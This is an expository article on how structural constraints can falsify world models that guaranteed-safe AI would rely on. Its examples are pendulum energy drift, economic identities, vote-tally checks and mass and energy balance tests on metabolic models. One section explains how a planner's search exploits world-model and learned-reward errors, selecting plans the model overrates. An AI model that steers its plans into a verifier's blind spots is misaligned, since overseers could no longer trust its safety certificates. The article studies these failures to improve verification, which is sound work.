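# Testing world models of societies, economies and living systems without exact physical laws

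## Why physical laws can expose a wrong model, and why they rarely do so for societies or organisms

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system responds to actions. A planning AI uses one to predict what its actions would do, and an inspector can use one to check whether those actions are safe. Engineers have long built such models for aircraft and vehicles, where they can rely on the laws of physics. In medicine, finance or public administration, an AI's actions affect cells, markets and institutions, for which few exact laws exist.

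A world model learned from data can be tested by comparing its predictions with what happened, but only for actions that someone has tried. A safety check must also cover untried actions, which have no recorded outcomes. Physical laws help because they rule out some predictions even when nobody knows the right answer. One such prediction is enough to show that the model is wrong.

### The world model in guaranteed-safe AI

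Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, grouped several research programmes under the name guaranteed-safe AI. All of them aim at a quantitative guarantee of safety, which trials alone cannot give. Such a system has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable;
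- a verifier, which checks the AI against the specification and issues a certificate. The certificate may be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

One example is a machine that synthesises DNA to order. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system has to verify that the risk from a sequence stays below a set limit.

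The certificate proves safety only within the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous sequence of actions will have harmless effects, the proof can be correct and the sequence still dangerous. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues show that a plan proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in a thousand and a plan of a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. The proof does not supply ε, so someone has to determine it by examining the model.

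Checks on the model's form reveal little about ε. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), five language models wrote 135 world models of nine simple games. All but one passed an automatic audit, which checked, among other things, that each model ran, that its probabilities summed to one and that its states and actions fitted together. Only 28 of the 134 that passed exactly matched the reference model that the researchers had written for the game, and the main error was adding structure that the game did not contain. Some mismatches may be harmless, since two people can divide the same game into states more or less finely, but a planner that uses a model of the wrong game will solve the wrong problem even if it plans without error.

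Good forecasts are not sufficient either. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a driving model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety argument must establish how the risk changes when visibility worsens during a journey, and a correlation in past data may not be enough to establish this.

### Why an optimiser makes small errors matter

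An optimiser is any process, such as a planning AI, that searches for the action a model scores highest. Each score is the action's true value plus an error, so an action can score highest because it is good or because it has a large error in its favour. The search therefore tends to select actions that the model overrates, even if the errors average to zero across all actions.

Suppose an optimiser picks the action that a model scores highest from a thousand equally good actions, and the model's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of one point. On average, the chosen action's score will exceed its true value by about 3.2 points. With only ten actions, the excess is about 1.5 points. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the excess is larger with a thousand actions because the optimiser is selecting the largest of more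 errors.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal version. Two models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in strictly opposite orders. If the set of policies includes every rule that may change from one time step to the next, any two models that order the policies differently are exploitable, except for trivial models that score all policies the same. The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but not how much harm it does. The paper therefore also defines a tolerance for small reversals and derives a planning horizon within which no reversal exceeds it.

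A missing rule in a world model can severely reduce a planner's performance. In the simulated control tasks of *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a planner used a world model, written as computer code, that lacked one rule of the environment. The planner got stuck at a boundary in every episode and lost nearly all the return it collected with the true model.

Ordinary accuracy checks may give no warning. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied robot planners that scored plans using a measure learned from people's preferences. The errors were in the scoring, not in a model of how the robot moves, but search favours plans that benefit from errors in the same way. Harder search lowered the true return on every task except one. On a drawer task, the learned scorer was right on 88 per cent of held-out test examples, yet its scores for the plans the planner considered had a correlation of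 only 0.07 with the true rewards. The test examples came from a different population than the plans.

How badly an optimiser exploits a model depends on the task and the planning horizon, and the model's own scores are a poor guide to it. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on one simulated task, probably because the planner looked a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), predicted returns exceeded actual returns for every planner, partly because the training method tends to produce high estimates. A planner that followed the model's gradients might be expected to find the model's faults faster, but its excess was close to that of planners that sampled plans at random and kept the good ones. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) treats the failed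 plans as adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a search has shaped so that a model errs on them, and reports that the world models it examined cannot recognise them, so the check has to come from outside the model.

### A pendulum that gains energy

A frictionless pendulum is about the simplest system in which physics supplies such a check. Two numbers describe its state: the angle q from the vertical and the momentum p. In units that set mass, length and gravity to one, its total energy is

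H = ½p² + (1 − cos q),

the energy of motion plus the energy of height. The laws of motion are dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −sin q. The energy therefore changes at the rate p × (−sin q) + sin q × p, which is zero at every moment. H is an invariant: a quantity that must stay the same in every possible run of the real system.

Suppose a simulator releases the pendulum from rest at an angle of 1 radian, where the energy is 1 − cos 1 = 0.4597. A few swings later, the simulated bob stops momentarily at 1.1 radians, where the energy is 0.5464. The difference of 0.0867 is the residual, the amount by which the prediction misses the constraint. A frictionless pendulum cannot gain energy when nobody pushes it, so the simulator is wrong. We can tell this without knowing where the bob should have been. Showing that a model is wrong by finding a prediction that breaks a constraint is called falsification.

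Real learned simulators fail in this way. Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, trained an ordinary neural network on simulated swings. Over a third of a swing its predictions were nearly indistinguishable by eye from the reference solution. Over about sixteen swings, its energy strayed from the starting value by up to 0.009 on average across five training runs, which themselves varied a good deal. That is about one per cent of the largest starting energy in the data. It is also more than a hundred million times the drift of the reference solution, so nobody could put it down to rounding. (The measure counts losses of energy as well as gains; either one falsifies the model.)

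Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, saw the same thing in a diffusion model, a network that generates each step by removing noise from a random draw. Its predicted pendulum paths had a mean squared error of only 0.00034. But even though the researchers nudged every step back towards a learned estimate of the starting energy, the energy along a single path varied with a standard deviation of 0.023, when the true standard deviation is practically zero.

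An energy test can show that a model is wrong but not that it is right. A simulator that left the bob hanging motionless in mid-air at 1 radian would conserve energy perfectly. Kemunto and colleagues also trained a network that first learns an energy function and then derives the motion from it. The network's energy drift levelled off early at about 0.0002, but its error in position and momentum kept growing, by a factor of more than a thousand between the shortest and the longest predictions.

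The invariant must also apply to the system being modelled. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced this kind of network, included measurements from a real pendulum. The measured energy was not quite constant, while the energy in the network's predictions was roughly constant. A constraint for a closed, frictionless system will reject a correct model of a pendulum that loses energy to the air.

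Physics also provides checks on pairs of predictions. A symmetry test makes a change that doesn't affect the system's laws. For example, if the pendulum starts from the left instead of the right, its predicted motion should be the mirror image of the original. A metamorphic test is more general. The tester changes the input in a way whose effect on the output is known beforehand, then checks for that effect. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives an example: negating a number must leave its square unchanged.

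Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed the method for software whose output is hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance between two points must also be the same in both directions, so a program that reports two different distances has an error.

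### What changes with people, markets and cells

People and cells obey the conservation of energy, but hardly anyone models a market to predict its energy. The quantities of interest, such as price, trust, the number of infections or the activity of a gene, are coarse summaries of a vast number of physical details. A signed contract and an unsigned one can have the same energy, so conservation of energy permits both.

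These summaries have no conserved total of their own. When a share's price falls by half, the lost value does not turn up somewhere else. An infected person can infect three others and remain infected. Trust between two firms can disappear without anyone else gaining it, and a cell constantly makes and breaks down RNA copies of a gene. A model that predicts a doubling of any of these quantities may be badly wrong, but we can't show this by checking a conserved total, as we can with the pendulum's energy.

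Societies and organisms are also open systems. A cell takes in nutrients and expels waste, a city gains and loses residents, and money flows into and out of a bank. For things that can be counted, the change in a stock still equals what came in minus what went out, plus what was made minus what was destroyed. But this balance can expose a wrong model only if somebody measures the flows. Otherwise, any mismatch can be explained as an unrecorded arrival or departure. Similarly, if strangers push a pendulum at unrecorded moments, a rise in its energy doesn't show whether the simulator is wrong.

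Symmetries are also less dependable in societies and organisms. A pendulum released tomorrow will swing as it did today, but a market that reopens after a rule change, or after a panic that its traders remember, may not behave as it did before. Approximate relations do exist, but breaking one is weaker evidence of a fault than breaking an exact rule, such as one for squaring numbers. In tests of language models, Terragni's group examined 937 apparent violations of metamorphic relations, such as the rule that a paraphrase should leave the answer unchanged, and judged only about 62 per cent of them to be real faults. In many of the other cases, the paraphrase had changed the meaning or both answers were acceptable.

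A computer might be able to find the missing invariants in the data. Bukowski and colleagues tried something similar with a pendulum, whose energy is a known invariant. They trained a network to produce a quantity that stays constant along each path of the pendulum and differs between paths. The result had almost no correlation with the energy, and came close to it only when they gave the network the true energy at the start of each path. Since constancy alone was not enough to identify the right quantity for a pendulum, it probably won't be enough for a labour market.

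Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may not be possible to write a sufficiently accurate world model by hand for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. A machine would then have to learn or generate the model, and they note that many learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in novel situations. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and open to inspection, and suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person instead.

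Their most ambitious proposal is to derive world models from fundamental physics, with a proof that each simplification is sound. This would take immense computation, and they point out that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans. Toxicity depends on what human cells are like, which is a fact about the present state of the world that has to be learned from observation, not derived from the laws of motion.

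They argue that the approach is not hopeless, because the AI systems that cause most concern are ones that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This may well be right, but it does not help an inspector find out which of several candidate models are wrong. Confining the guarantees to physical effects would not help much either. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the unforeseen consequences of AI fall on the human social world as much as on the physical one, so a world model with a veto over an AI's outputs has to forecast both.

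Anyone testing a model of a society, economy or living system has to rely on weaker constraints than the conservation of energy. Some are exact but cover only part of the system. For example, the number of atoms entering a chemical reaction must equal the number leaving it. Other constraints hold only if people or organisms behave in an assumed way. Which constraints exist for each kind of system, and which errors can we detect with them?

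## How much a constraint can rule out

A structural constraint is any relation that a model's predictions must satisfy, whatever the unknown details of the system. If a prediction violates the constraint, the model, the data or the constraint itself may be wrong. Many wrong predictions satisfy most constraints, so a model that passes such a test may still be badly wrong.

### What a violation proves

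An accounting identity is an equation that is true by the definition of its terms. For example, total spending equals total receipts because every payment has a payer and a recipient. A physical balance, such as the conservation of atoms in a chemical reaction, is a law of nature rather than a definition, but it is just as strict. If a model's output violates either kind, the model or its starting data is wrong.

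When a total fails to balance, it takes further work to find the cause. Zhou and Snyder (2026) did this in *TableVision* for software that reads old printed election returns. Each column in these returns lists a candidate's votes by town above a printed county total. The paper splits a column's residual, the gap between its sum and the printed total, into three parts: the book's own errors, the effect of missing or surplus rows, and misread digits. In an 1894 Iowa register, Delaware County's columns fell short because the software had mistaken the line for Union township for a heading, although it had read the digits correctly. In a 1940 Wisconsin volume, the error was in the book, which printed a county total of 64 votes for a candidate who received 77 in the city of Oshkosh alone. A population forecast can likewise fail to balance because the census missed people or because the model leaves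 out emigration.

An identity can expose bad data only if somebody measured its terms separately. If a statistics office measures total spending and investment and calculates consumption by subtraction, the three figures will add up even if both measurements are poor. Engineers who check meters in industrial plants face the same limit. According to *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024), the statistical tests that find a faulty meter all need redundant measurements.

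A symmetry test compares two predictions from the same model, so it needs no record of what happened. For example, recording every sum of money in pence instead of pounds makes the numbers a hundred times larger but changes nothing in the economy. If the tester converts every input this way and the model then predicts higher unemployment, the model is wrong, and the data can't be the cause.

The claim that people would buy the same goods if all prices, wages, savings and debts doubled is a behavioural restriction, a relation that holds only if people or organisms behave in an assumed way. Some people may feel richer when their pay doubles, even if it buys no more than before. A model that breaks the restriction may therefore be wrong, or it may correctly describe people who don't behave as assumed. A pass is also hard to interpret, because someone's recorded choices can pass a test of consistency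 even if the person is not truly consistent (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli, 2026).

Even an exact constraint can fail when a modeller applies it to averages. In every shop, revenue equals price times quantity. If one shop sells 30 loaves at £1 and another sells 10 at £3, each takes £30. But the average price is £2 and the average quantity is 20, which multiply to £40 rather than the average revenue of £30. Constraints that only involve sums still hold, because the shops' revenues add up to the same total however we group them.

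In *Only Linear Constraints Survive Coarse-Graining*, Groom and Oliveira (2026) measured the harm from enforcing a constraint that doesn't hold for the data. They removed the fine detail from a simulated turbulent flow and trained neural networks on what was left. The coarse flow still obeyed the rule that fluid neither appears nor vanishes, but it no longer obeyed the energy balance, because energy kept arriving from movements too small to appear in the data. When the researchers forced the predictions to obey a balance that omitted this incoming energy, the flow ended up with 20.9 per cent too little energy. They corrected this by adding a constant for the missing supply, estimated from the coarse data. Models of economies and ecosystems nearly always work with totals and averages, so a tester must first check that the constraint holds for those.

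### Errors that leave no residual

Many exact constraints are linear: they say that some quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number, add up to a known total. Suppose a model predicts n quantities, which we write as a list x, and there are m such constraints. We can write them all as

Ax = b,

where A is a table of the fixed numbers, with one row for each constraint, and b lists the known totals. The true outcome x satisfies the equation. If the model predicts x + e, where e is its error, the residual is

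A(x + e) − b = Ae.

The residuals therefore depend on e only through Ae, as Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) also show in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*. The null space of A is the set of changes to a prediction that leave every residual at zero, so the constraints cannot detect an error in the null space, however large.

A column of votes has a single constraint, which is that the towns' votes must add up to the total. If exactly one number in the column is wrong, the sum fails. But if the software shifts every town's votes down one row and moves the last town's votes to the first, the sum still holds. Zhou and Snyder prove that an error goes unnoticed exactly when the mistakes in the rows add up to the mistake in the total, so every reordering of the rows passes. Some books also print subtotals for groups of towns. These extra constraints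 make the null space smaller, so a swap between towns in different groups can now be detected.

We can split any error into a part that lies in the null space and a part at right angles to it, which the constraints can detect. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (Attari, Fan and Royset, 2026) uses this split for traffic forecasts, where the cars entering a junction must match the cars leaving it. If m constraints on n quantities are independent, they can detect errors in m of n perpendicular directions. An error in a random direction has on average 1/n of its squared size in each of these, and so m/n in the detectable ones. Beucler and colleagues used a network to predict 218 quantities for a column of the atmosphere, subject to four conservation laws. A random error in its output would have, on average, less than 2 per cent of its squared size in detectable directions.

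The visible share of an error differs from the chance of catching it. If the constraints are exact and the data have no noise, any visible part is enough to reject the model, and a random error will almost always have one. The share matters when the data are noisy, because the visible part must then be large enough to stand out. Real errors are also not random, so they may have no visible part. For example, economists often build an identity into their equations, which puts all of the model's errors in the null space.

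Consider an economy without foreign trade, where output Y is the sum of household consumption C, investment I and government spending G:

Y = C + I + G.

Investment and government spending total 200. Households in the true economy consume C = 50 + 0.5Y, so Y = 250 + 0.5Y, which gives Y = 500 and C = 300. Model A instead assumes that C = −75 + 0.75Y, so Y = 125 + 0.75Y. This gives the same Y and C, so the model fits the present perfectly.

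Now the government raises its spending by 20. In the true economy, Y = 270 + 0.5Y, so output rises to 540. In model A, Y = 145 + 0.75Y, so output rises to 580. Model B, which forecasts each quantity separately, also predicts output of 580 but predicts consumption of 350.

| | Y | C | I + G | Residual, Y − C − (I + G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase: truth and model A | 500 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
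| After the increase: truth | 540 | 320 | 220 | 0 |
| After the increase: model A | 580 | 360 | 220 | 0 |
| After the increase: model B | 580 | 350 | 220 | 10 |

Model B violates the identity and model A satisfies it, although model B is closer to the truth. Model A overstates output and consumption by 40 each, so the two errors cancel. Model B overstates output by 40 and consumption by 30, so the identity reveals only the difference of 10. With three quantities and one constraint, a random error would have, on average, a third of its squared size in the direction the constraint tests, compared with about 1.3 per cent for model B's error.

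A model can pass and still be wrong by any amount. Model A has the wrong slope, which is the share of each extra pound of output that households spend, but the identity holds for any slope. A model with a slope of 0.9 that fits the present just as well would predict an output of 700 after the increase. As the slope approaches one, the predicted output grows without limit.

A planner that relied on model A to reach an output of 580 would raise government spending by 20, but the true economy would need an increase of 40. Output would fall 40 short of the target, even though every forecast the planner used had balanced.

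Another constraint is that consumption can't be negative, even when output is zero. If consumption follows a straight line all the way down to zero output, only slopes up to 0.6 fit both this constraint and the present figures. If the slope is also not negative, output after the increase must lie between 520 and 550. The constraint rules out model A, which predicts consumption of −75 at zero output. But it does not apply if the model's line was only meant for outputs near 500.

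### Rules that permit a range of outcomes

A rule such as "consumption can't be negative" permits a range of outcomes. To judge such a rule, we need to know its power, which is how likely it is to reject a wrong model. A simple measure is the share of all possible outcomes that the rule permits. If it permits 90 per cent of them, a model that produces outcomes at random will pass nine times out of ten.

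A high pass rate may therefore mean very little. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, discuss this problem for tests of whether people's purchases are consistent. When the data pass, it is hard to know whether the theory is right or the test so undemanding that almost anything would pass. They use an index that comes from Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*:

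index = pass rate − share of possible outcomes permitted.

The index runs from −1 to 1. A score of zero means that real data pass no more often than random data.

Demuynck (2015), in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, calculated the index for 671 Spanish households. When he tested whether a single fixed set of preferences could explain everything a household bought, the index was 0.012, and its confidence interval included zero. His figures imply that about 92 per cent of the households passed, but so would about 91 per cent of households that spent their budgets at random. Another theory treated smoking as a habit that builds up and wears off. Only about 53 per cent of the households passed this test, but the index was higher, at 0.15, because only about 38 per cent of random spending passed. The theory that households plan their spending over time without forming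 habits was so strict that only one household seems to have passed.

The result depends on what we count as possible. Real households don't spend at random, and plausible models don't predict that they do. A rule might reject nearly all random spending and still accept most of the mistakes a competent modeller would make. Counting how many rival models a rule would reject is more useful.

The index also fails for exact equations. If we plot every possible forecast of Y, C and I + G as a point in space, the forecasts that satisfy the spending identity form a flat sheet, which has no volume. The permitted share is therefore zero, the strictest possible score, even though the identity accepts forecasts of both 580 and 700. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, describes the same flaw for theories that take the form of an equation with adjustable parameters.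 *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) offers a measure based on distance instead. It tests how closely a theory can match generated hypothetical data, since a theory that can come close to any data rules out little.

Einsiedler applied a measure of this kind to three theories of how people value gambles. The equations alone ruled out little conceivable behaviour, but limiting their parameters to values that earlier researchers considered plausible ruled out most of what remained. Similarly, in the spending example, good evidence about the slope would rule out far more than the identity does. But that evidence would come from past behaviour, and people may behave differently under a new policy.

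The value of a pass also depends on how good the models were to begin with. Zhou and Snyder compared the column sums that their check had accepted with official returns, and 933 of the 934 they could test were right. They then applied the check to the output of four weaker readers on three badly scanned pages. Across all the settings they tried, 23 columns passed, and all were wrong. Someone who generates thousands of poor world models and keeps the few that pass could get a similar result.

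### Enforcing a constraint or testing it

A builder can also design a model so that it is unable to break a constraint. One method takes the model's raw prediction and moves it to the nearest point where the constraints hold. If p is the raw prediction, the corrected one is

p − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ap − b),

where Aᵀ is the table A with its rows and columns exchanged. The correction removes the visible part of the error and leaves the rest as it was. It changes model B's forecast from Y = 580, C = 350 and I + G = 220 to roughly 576.7, 353.3 and 223.3. The figures now balance, but the forecast's distance from the truth has only fallen from 50 to 49.7. The figure for I + G, which was right, is now wrong.

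Groom and Oliveira found a similar pattern when they applied such a correction to their coarse turbulence. The largest violation of the rule that fluid neither appears nor vanishes fell from 0.51 to 0.0000005, but the error after one step hardly changed. By step 64, every method they tried did worse than a forecast of no motion. The correction did help keep long simulations from running out of control. After 448 steps, the energy was within a factor of ten of its starting value in 87 per cent of runs with the correction, compared with 18 per cent without it.

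Enforcing constraints can also improve accuracy. *An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes a model of reactions among five chemicals that can only predict changes that conserve nitrogen and oxygen. Its mean squared error on the training data was less than a third of an unconstrained network's. This may be partly because the model had two constraints on five quantities, a far larger proportion than four on 218.

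Another way to enforce a constraint is to calculate one quantity from the others. The builder of model B could replace its consumption forecast with C = 580 − 220 = 360. The figures would balance, but the error in consumption would grow from 30 to 40, because this adds the residual of 10 to C. If the builder instead calculated output as 350 + 220 = 570, the error in output would fall from 40 to 30, but the builder couldn't tell from the identity alone which choice is better.

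Beucler and colleagues saw this happen in their climate network, which predicted 214 quantities directly and calculated the last four from the conservation laws. Its overall squared error was within 3 per cent of the best unconstrained network's. But the calculated quantities had larger errors, and when the researchers calculated the remainder at a different height in the atmosphere, the larger errors moved there. They could remove the extra error by giving those quantities more weight in training. They warn that a network that obeys the conservation laws may still fail far outside its training data, for example in the tropics of a warmer climate.

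Once a model enforces a constraint, testing the model against that constraint can't show whether the model is right, because a wrong model is as certain to pass as a right one. Zhou and Snyder refuse to fill in a missing figure from a total for this reason. In one column for Polk County, Iowa, in 1916, a single figure was illegible. The other 75 added up to 12,354 and the printed total was 12,621, so subtraction gives 267. If they had entered 267, the column would have balanced even if other figures were wrong, and the new figure would have been off by the sum of their errors. They calculate that a county-sized column repaired this way has nearly twice the error rate of unchecked readings.

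An inspector can still run the test on the raw prediction, before the correction, if the builder adds the correction after training. But if the correction is in place during training, as it is for Attari and colleagues, it cancels every change to the raw prediction in the visible directions. Training then does not push the raw prediction to balance, so its residual is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

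Some builders instead use a penalty during training, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, so a model can still fail the test. In the climate network, though, a heavier penalty led to smaller violations and larger prediction errors, so a small residual may only reflect a heavy penalty.

A builder can also enforce some constraints and leave others for the inspector to test. The tested constraints must be independent of the enforced ones. For example, if a model forces every region's accounts to balance, the national account, which is their sum, will also balance, so testing it adds nothing.

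## Mass and energy balance in models of metabolism

Metabolism is the network of chemical reactions by which a cell turns nutrients into energy and new cell material. These reactions neither create nor destroy atoms, and a cell cannot get energy from nothing. Models of metabolism must therefore obey exact laws, which makes them easier to prove wrong than most other models of living systems. Biologists have tested large collections of published models against these laws, and many of the models failed.

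Researchers usually build such a model from an organism's genome. They look for genes that code for enzymes, the proteins that make particular reactions possible, and list those reactions. The result, a genome-scale metabolic model, can include thousands of reactions and thousands of metabolites, the substances that the reactions make and use up. Bioengineers search these models for genetic changes that would make a microbe produce more of a useful chemical, and medical researchers search them for enzymes that a new antibiotic could block.

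### How a metabolic model predicts growth

Consider a cell that takes in a nutrient N, converts it into a substance P with either of two enzymes, and uses up P as it grows. The rate at which a reaction runs is its flux. This table shows how many molecules of each metabolite a single run of each reaction adds or removes:

| | v₁: uptake of N | v₂: N → P, first enzyme | v₃: N → P, second enzyme | v₄: growth from P |
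|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

These numbers form the stoichiometric matrix, S, with a row for each metabolite and a column for each reaction. The flux vector, v, lists the four fluxes. Multiplying S by v gives the rate at which the amount of each metabolite changes, which is v₁ − v₂ − v₃ for N and v₂ + v₃ − v₄ for P. Modellers usually assume that the cell is in a steady state, where these amounts stay the same:

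Sv = 0.

Many flux vectors satisfy this equation, including one in which no reaction runs at all. Flux-balance analysis selects one by assuming that the cell grows as fast as it can. It solves this problem:

maximise the growth flux, subject to Sv = 0 and v_min ≤ v ≤ v_max.

The limits on v represent constraints such as how much of a nutrient is available or which reactions cannot run backwards. If the cell in the table can take in at most 10 units of N per hour, its maximum growth flux is 10. In a genome-scale model, growth is a reaction that uses the ingredients of a new cell in fixed proportions. The objective and the constraints are all linear, so the problem is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly even with thousands of reactions.

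The steady-state equation follows from the conservation of matter if the cell's contents are steady. Growth maximisation is a restriction on the cell's behaviour that may not hold. De Martino, Capuani and colleagues consider it unlikely that the cells of a multicellular organism normally maximise their growth (*Counting and Correcting Thermodynamically Infeasible Flux Cycles in Genome-Scale Metabolic Networks*, 2013).

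Flux-balance analysis enforces Sv = 0, where S is the stoichiometric matrix and v is the vector of reaction fluxes, so every prediction satisfies the equation even if S is wrong. To find errors, an inspector has to test S and the flux limits directly.

### Can every metabolite have a mass?

Gevorgyan, Poolman and Fell (2008), in *Detection of stoichiometric inconsistencies in biomolecular models*, proposed a test of the matrix. Every metabolite has a positive mass, and the two sides of every reaction must have the same total mass. If the vector m lists the masses, there must be some m with only positive entries for which

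mᵀS = 0,

where mᵀ is m written as a row. The test leaves out uptake, waste and growth, because these reactions move matter across the boundary of the model.

Radrich, Tsuruoka and colleagues (2010), in *Integration of metabolic databases for the reconstruction of genome-scale metabolic networks*, illustrate a failure with two reactions:

A → B

A → B + C

A and B must have the same mass in the first reaction, but in the second, A must have the same mass as B and C together. Both can hold only if C has no mass, so at least one of the reactions is wrong. If the first reaction can also run backwards, the model can turn A into B and C, turn B back into A, and repeat this forever, gaining a C each time.

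The inspector can check mass balance without knowing what any metabolite weighs, by using another linear programme to determine whether suitable masses exist. This is useful because databases often lack a definite formula for a substance. Radrich and colleagues list common causes of failure, such as entries for a whole class of substances ("primary alcohol") and for molecules without a fixed length, such as starch.

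Gevorgyan and colleagues used the test to find errors in a published model of yeast. Later surveys found many more. *PSAMM*, a paper about software for checking metabolic models, reports that only 18 of 57 models passed. One failed model contains two versions of a reaction, one with two extra hydrogen ions on one side. Running one version forwards and the other backwards makes hydrogen ions from nothing. The software identified hydrogen ions as the problem, but they take part in 460 of the model's reactions, so this did little to locate the faulty pair. *Isolating structural errors in reaction networks in systems biology* points out that the usual version of the test was not designed to locate errors, and offers an algorithm that traces them to small sets of reactions.

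*MEMOTE for standardized genome-scale metabolic model testing* (Lieven, Beber and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest survey, which covered 10,780 models from seven collections. About 70 per cent of published hand-built models had at least one unbalanced metabolite, but most models in BiGG, a database of carefully checked models, passed the balance test. Models from recent automatic software also passed, while those from an older automatic collection often failed.

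The mass test misses some obvious errors. A model whose only reaction turns a molecule of glucose into a molecule of water would pass, because the test allows both to have the same mass. Müller, Flamm and Stadler (2022), in *What makes a reaction network "chemical"?*, prove that for any network that passes, one can invent chemical formulas that balance every reaction, usually in infinitely many ways. A pass therefore shows that the reactions could describe some chemistry, but not necessarily the cell's. Comparing the real formulas on both sides of each reaction is a stricter check, but it requires a correct formula for every metabolite.

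*Pathway-Consensus Approach to Metabolic Network Reconstruction for Pseudomonas putida KT2440* reports that a mass test found 668 metabolites that one model of a soil bacterium did not conserve. One of them, coenzyme A, disappeared because somebody had left it out of the products of a reaction. The model also contained loops whose only overall effect was to turn the molecule NAD into NADH, a form that carries energy. The mass test did not detect these loops because it could give NAD and NADH the same mass.

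### Looking for energy from nothing

Cells store energy in a few kinds of molecule, of which ATP is the best known. A cell releases this energy by splitting ATP into ADP and phosphate, and it uses energy from nutrients to join them again. Both reactions rearrange the same atoms, so a set of reactions in a model can conserve every atom and still make ATP without energy from nutrients. Fritzemeier, Hartleb and colleagues (2017), in *Erroneous energy-generating cycles in published genome scale metabolic networks*, call such a set an energy-generating cycle.

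One of the simplest they found was in models of two bacteria, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and *Flavobacterium johnsoniae*. It consists of three reactions that carry substances across the cell membrane. The table counts what each adds to the outside of the cell:

| Step | Malate | Sodium ions | Protons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malate leaves with two protons | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Malate returns with a sodium ion | −1 | −1 | 0 |
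| A sodium ion leaves and a proton enters | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | +1 |

After each round, the malate and sodium are back where they started, but one more proton is outside the cell. Cells recharge ATP by letting protons flow back in through an enzyme called ATP synthase, so the model can recharge ATP by repeating the cycle. Every step conserves atoms, but the model has the wrong number of protons accompanying the malate or the sodium.

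To find such cycles, Fritzemeier and colleagues add a reaction to the model that splits ATP and lets its energy go to waste. They then stop all exchange with the outside world, so that the cell has no food, and solve another linear programme:

maximise the flux of the energy-wasting reaction, subject to Sv = 0, the limits on internal reactions, and zero exchange with the outside.

In a correct model the maximum is zero, because the cell has no energy to dissipate. A positive maximum means the model makes energy from nothing. The researchers repeated the test for 14 energy-carrying molecules, including ATP and NADH, and for protons pumped across a membrane.

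They tested 350 models from three databases, after removing any that could not grow even with every nutrient available:

| Database | Models tested | Models that made energy from nothing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGG (mostly hand-built or derived from hand-built models) | 79 | 3 | 4% |
| ModelSEED (automatically built) | 195 | 185 | 95% |
| MetaNetX (collected from other databases) | 76 | 50 | 66% |
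| All three | 350 | 238 | 68% |

The 68 per cent figure depends on the mix of databases, so it is not the failure rate of metabolic models in general. MetaNetX takes some of its models from the other two databases, so the samples may overlap. ModelSEED's developers describe its models as drafts that need further work by hand.

BiGG's failure rate is low partly because the builders of its *E. coli* models had already looked for this kind of error and blocked it, without necessarily correcting the cause. Researchers derived BiGG's models of 54 strains of the bacterium from a single hand-built model, iJO1366. The builders of iJO1366 had noticed that it made energy from nothing and had disabled six reactions to prevent this. When Fritzemeier and colleagues re-enabled those reactions, they found one energy-generating cycle in 45 of the 55 *E. coli* models and another in 46.

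### Repairing the models

Fritzemeier and colleagues also wrote an algorithm to repair the models. It shuts down as few reaction directions as it can so that the model makes no energy without nutrients but still grows with them. At first, the algorithm often shut down ATP synthase. This stopped most of the energy production without nutrients, but the model could no longer recharge ATP by respiration, which real cells do. The researchers then repeated the search without letting the algorithm shut down ATP synthase.

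The algorithm repaired 223 of the 238 faulty models. Most needed five or fewer changes, each of which restricted a reversible reaction to one direction. One yeast model was much harder to repair. After 60 hours, the best repair found still involved 76 changes, and the solver had shown that any repair would need at least 33.

The maximum growth rate fell in 206 of the 223 repaired models, typically by more than 25 per cent. Before the repair, these models would probably have overestimated what a microbe could produce.

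However, lower growth rates don't show that the repaired models are right. Blocking a reaction can stop a model from making energy from nothing without correcting the underlying error. In the malate example, the algorithm stopped malate from leaving with protons, but the mistake was in the number of protons. The reactions in a cycle may also all be real. Fritzemeier and colleagues point out that some may be possible in one environment and the rest in another, so that they never run together. A permanent repair would then remove a reaction that the cell can carry out.

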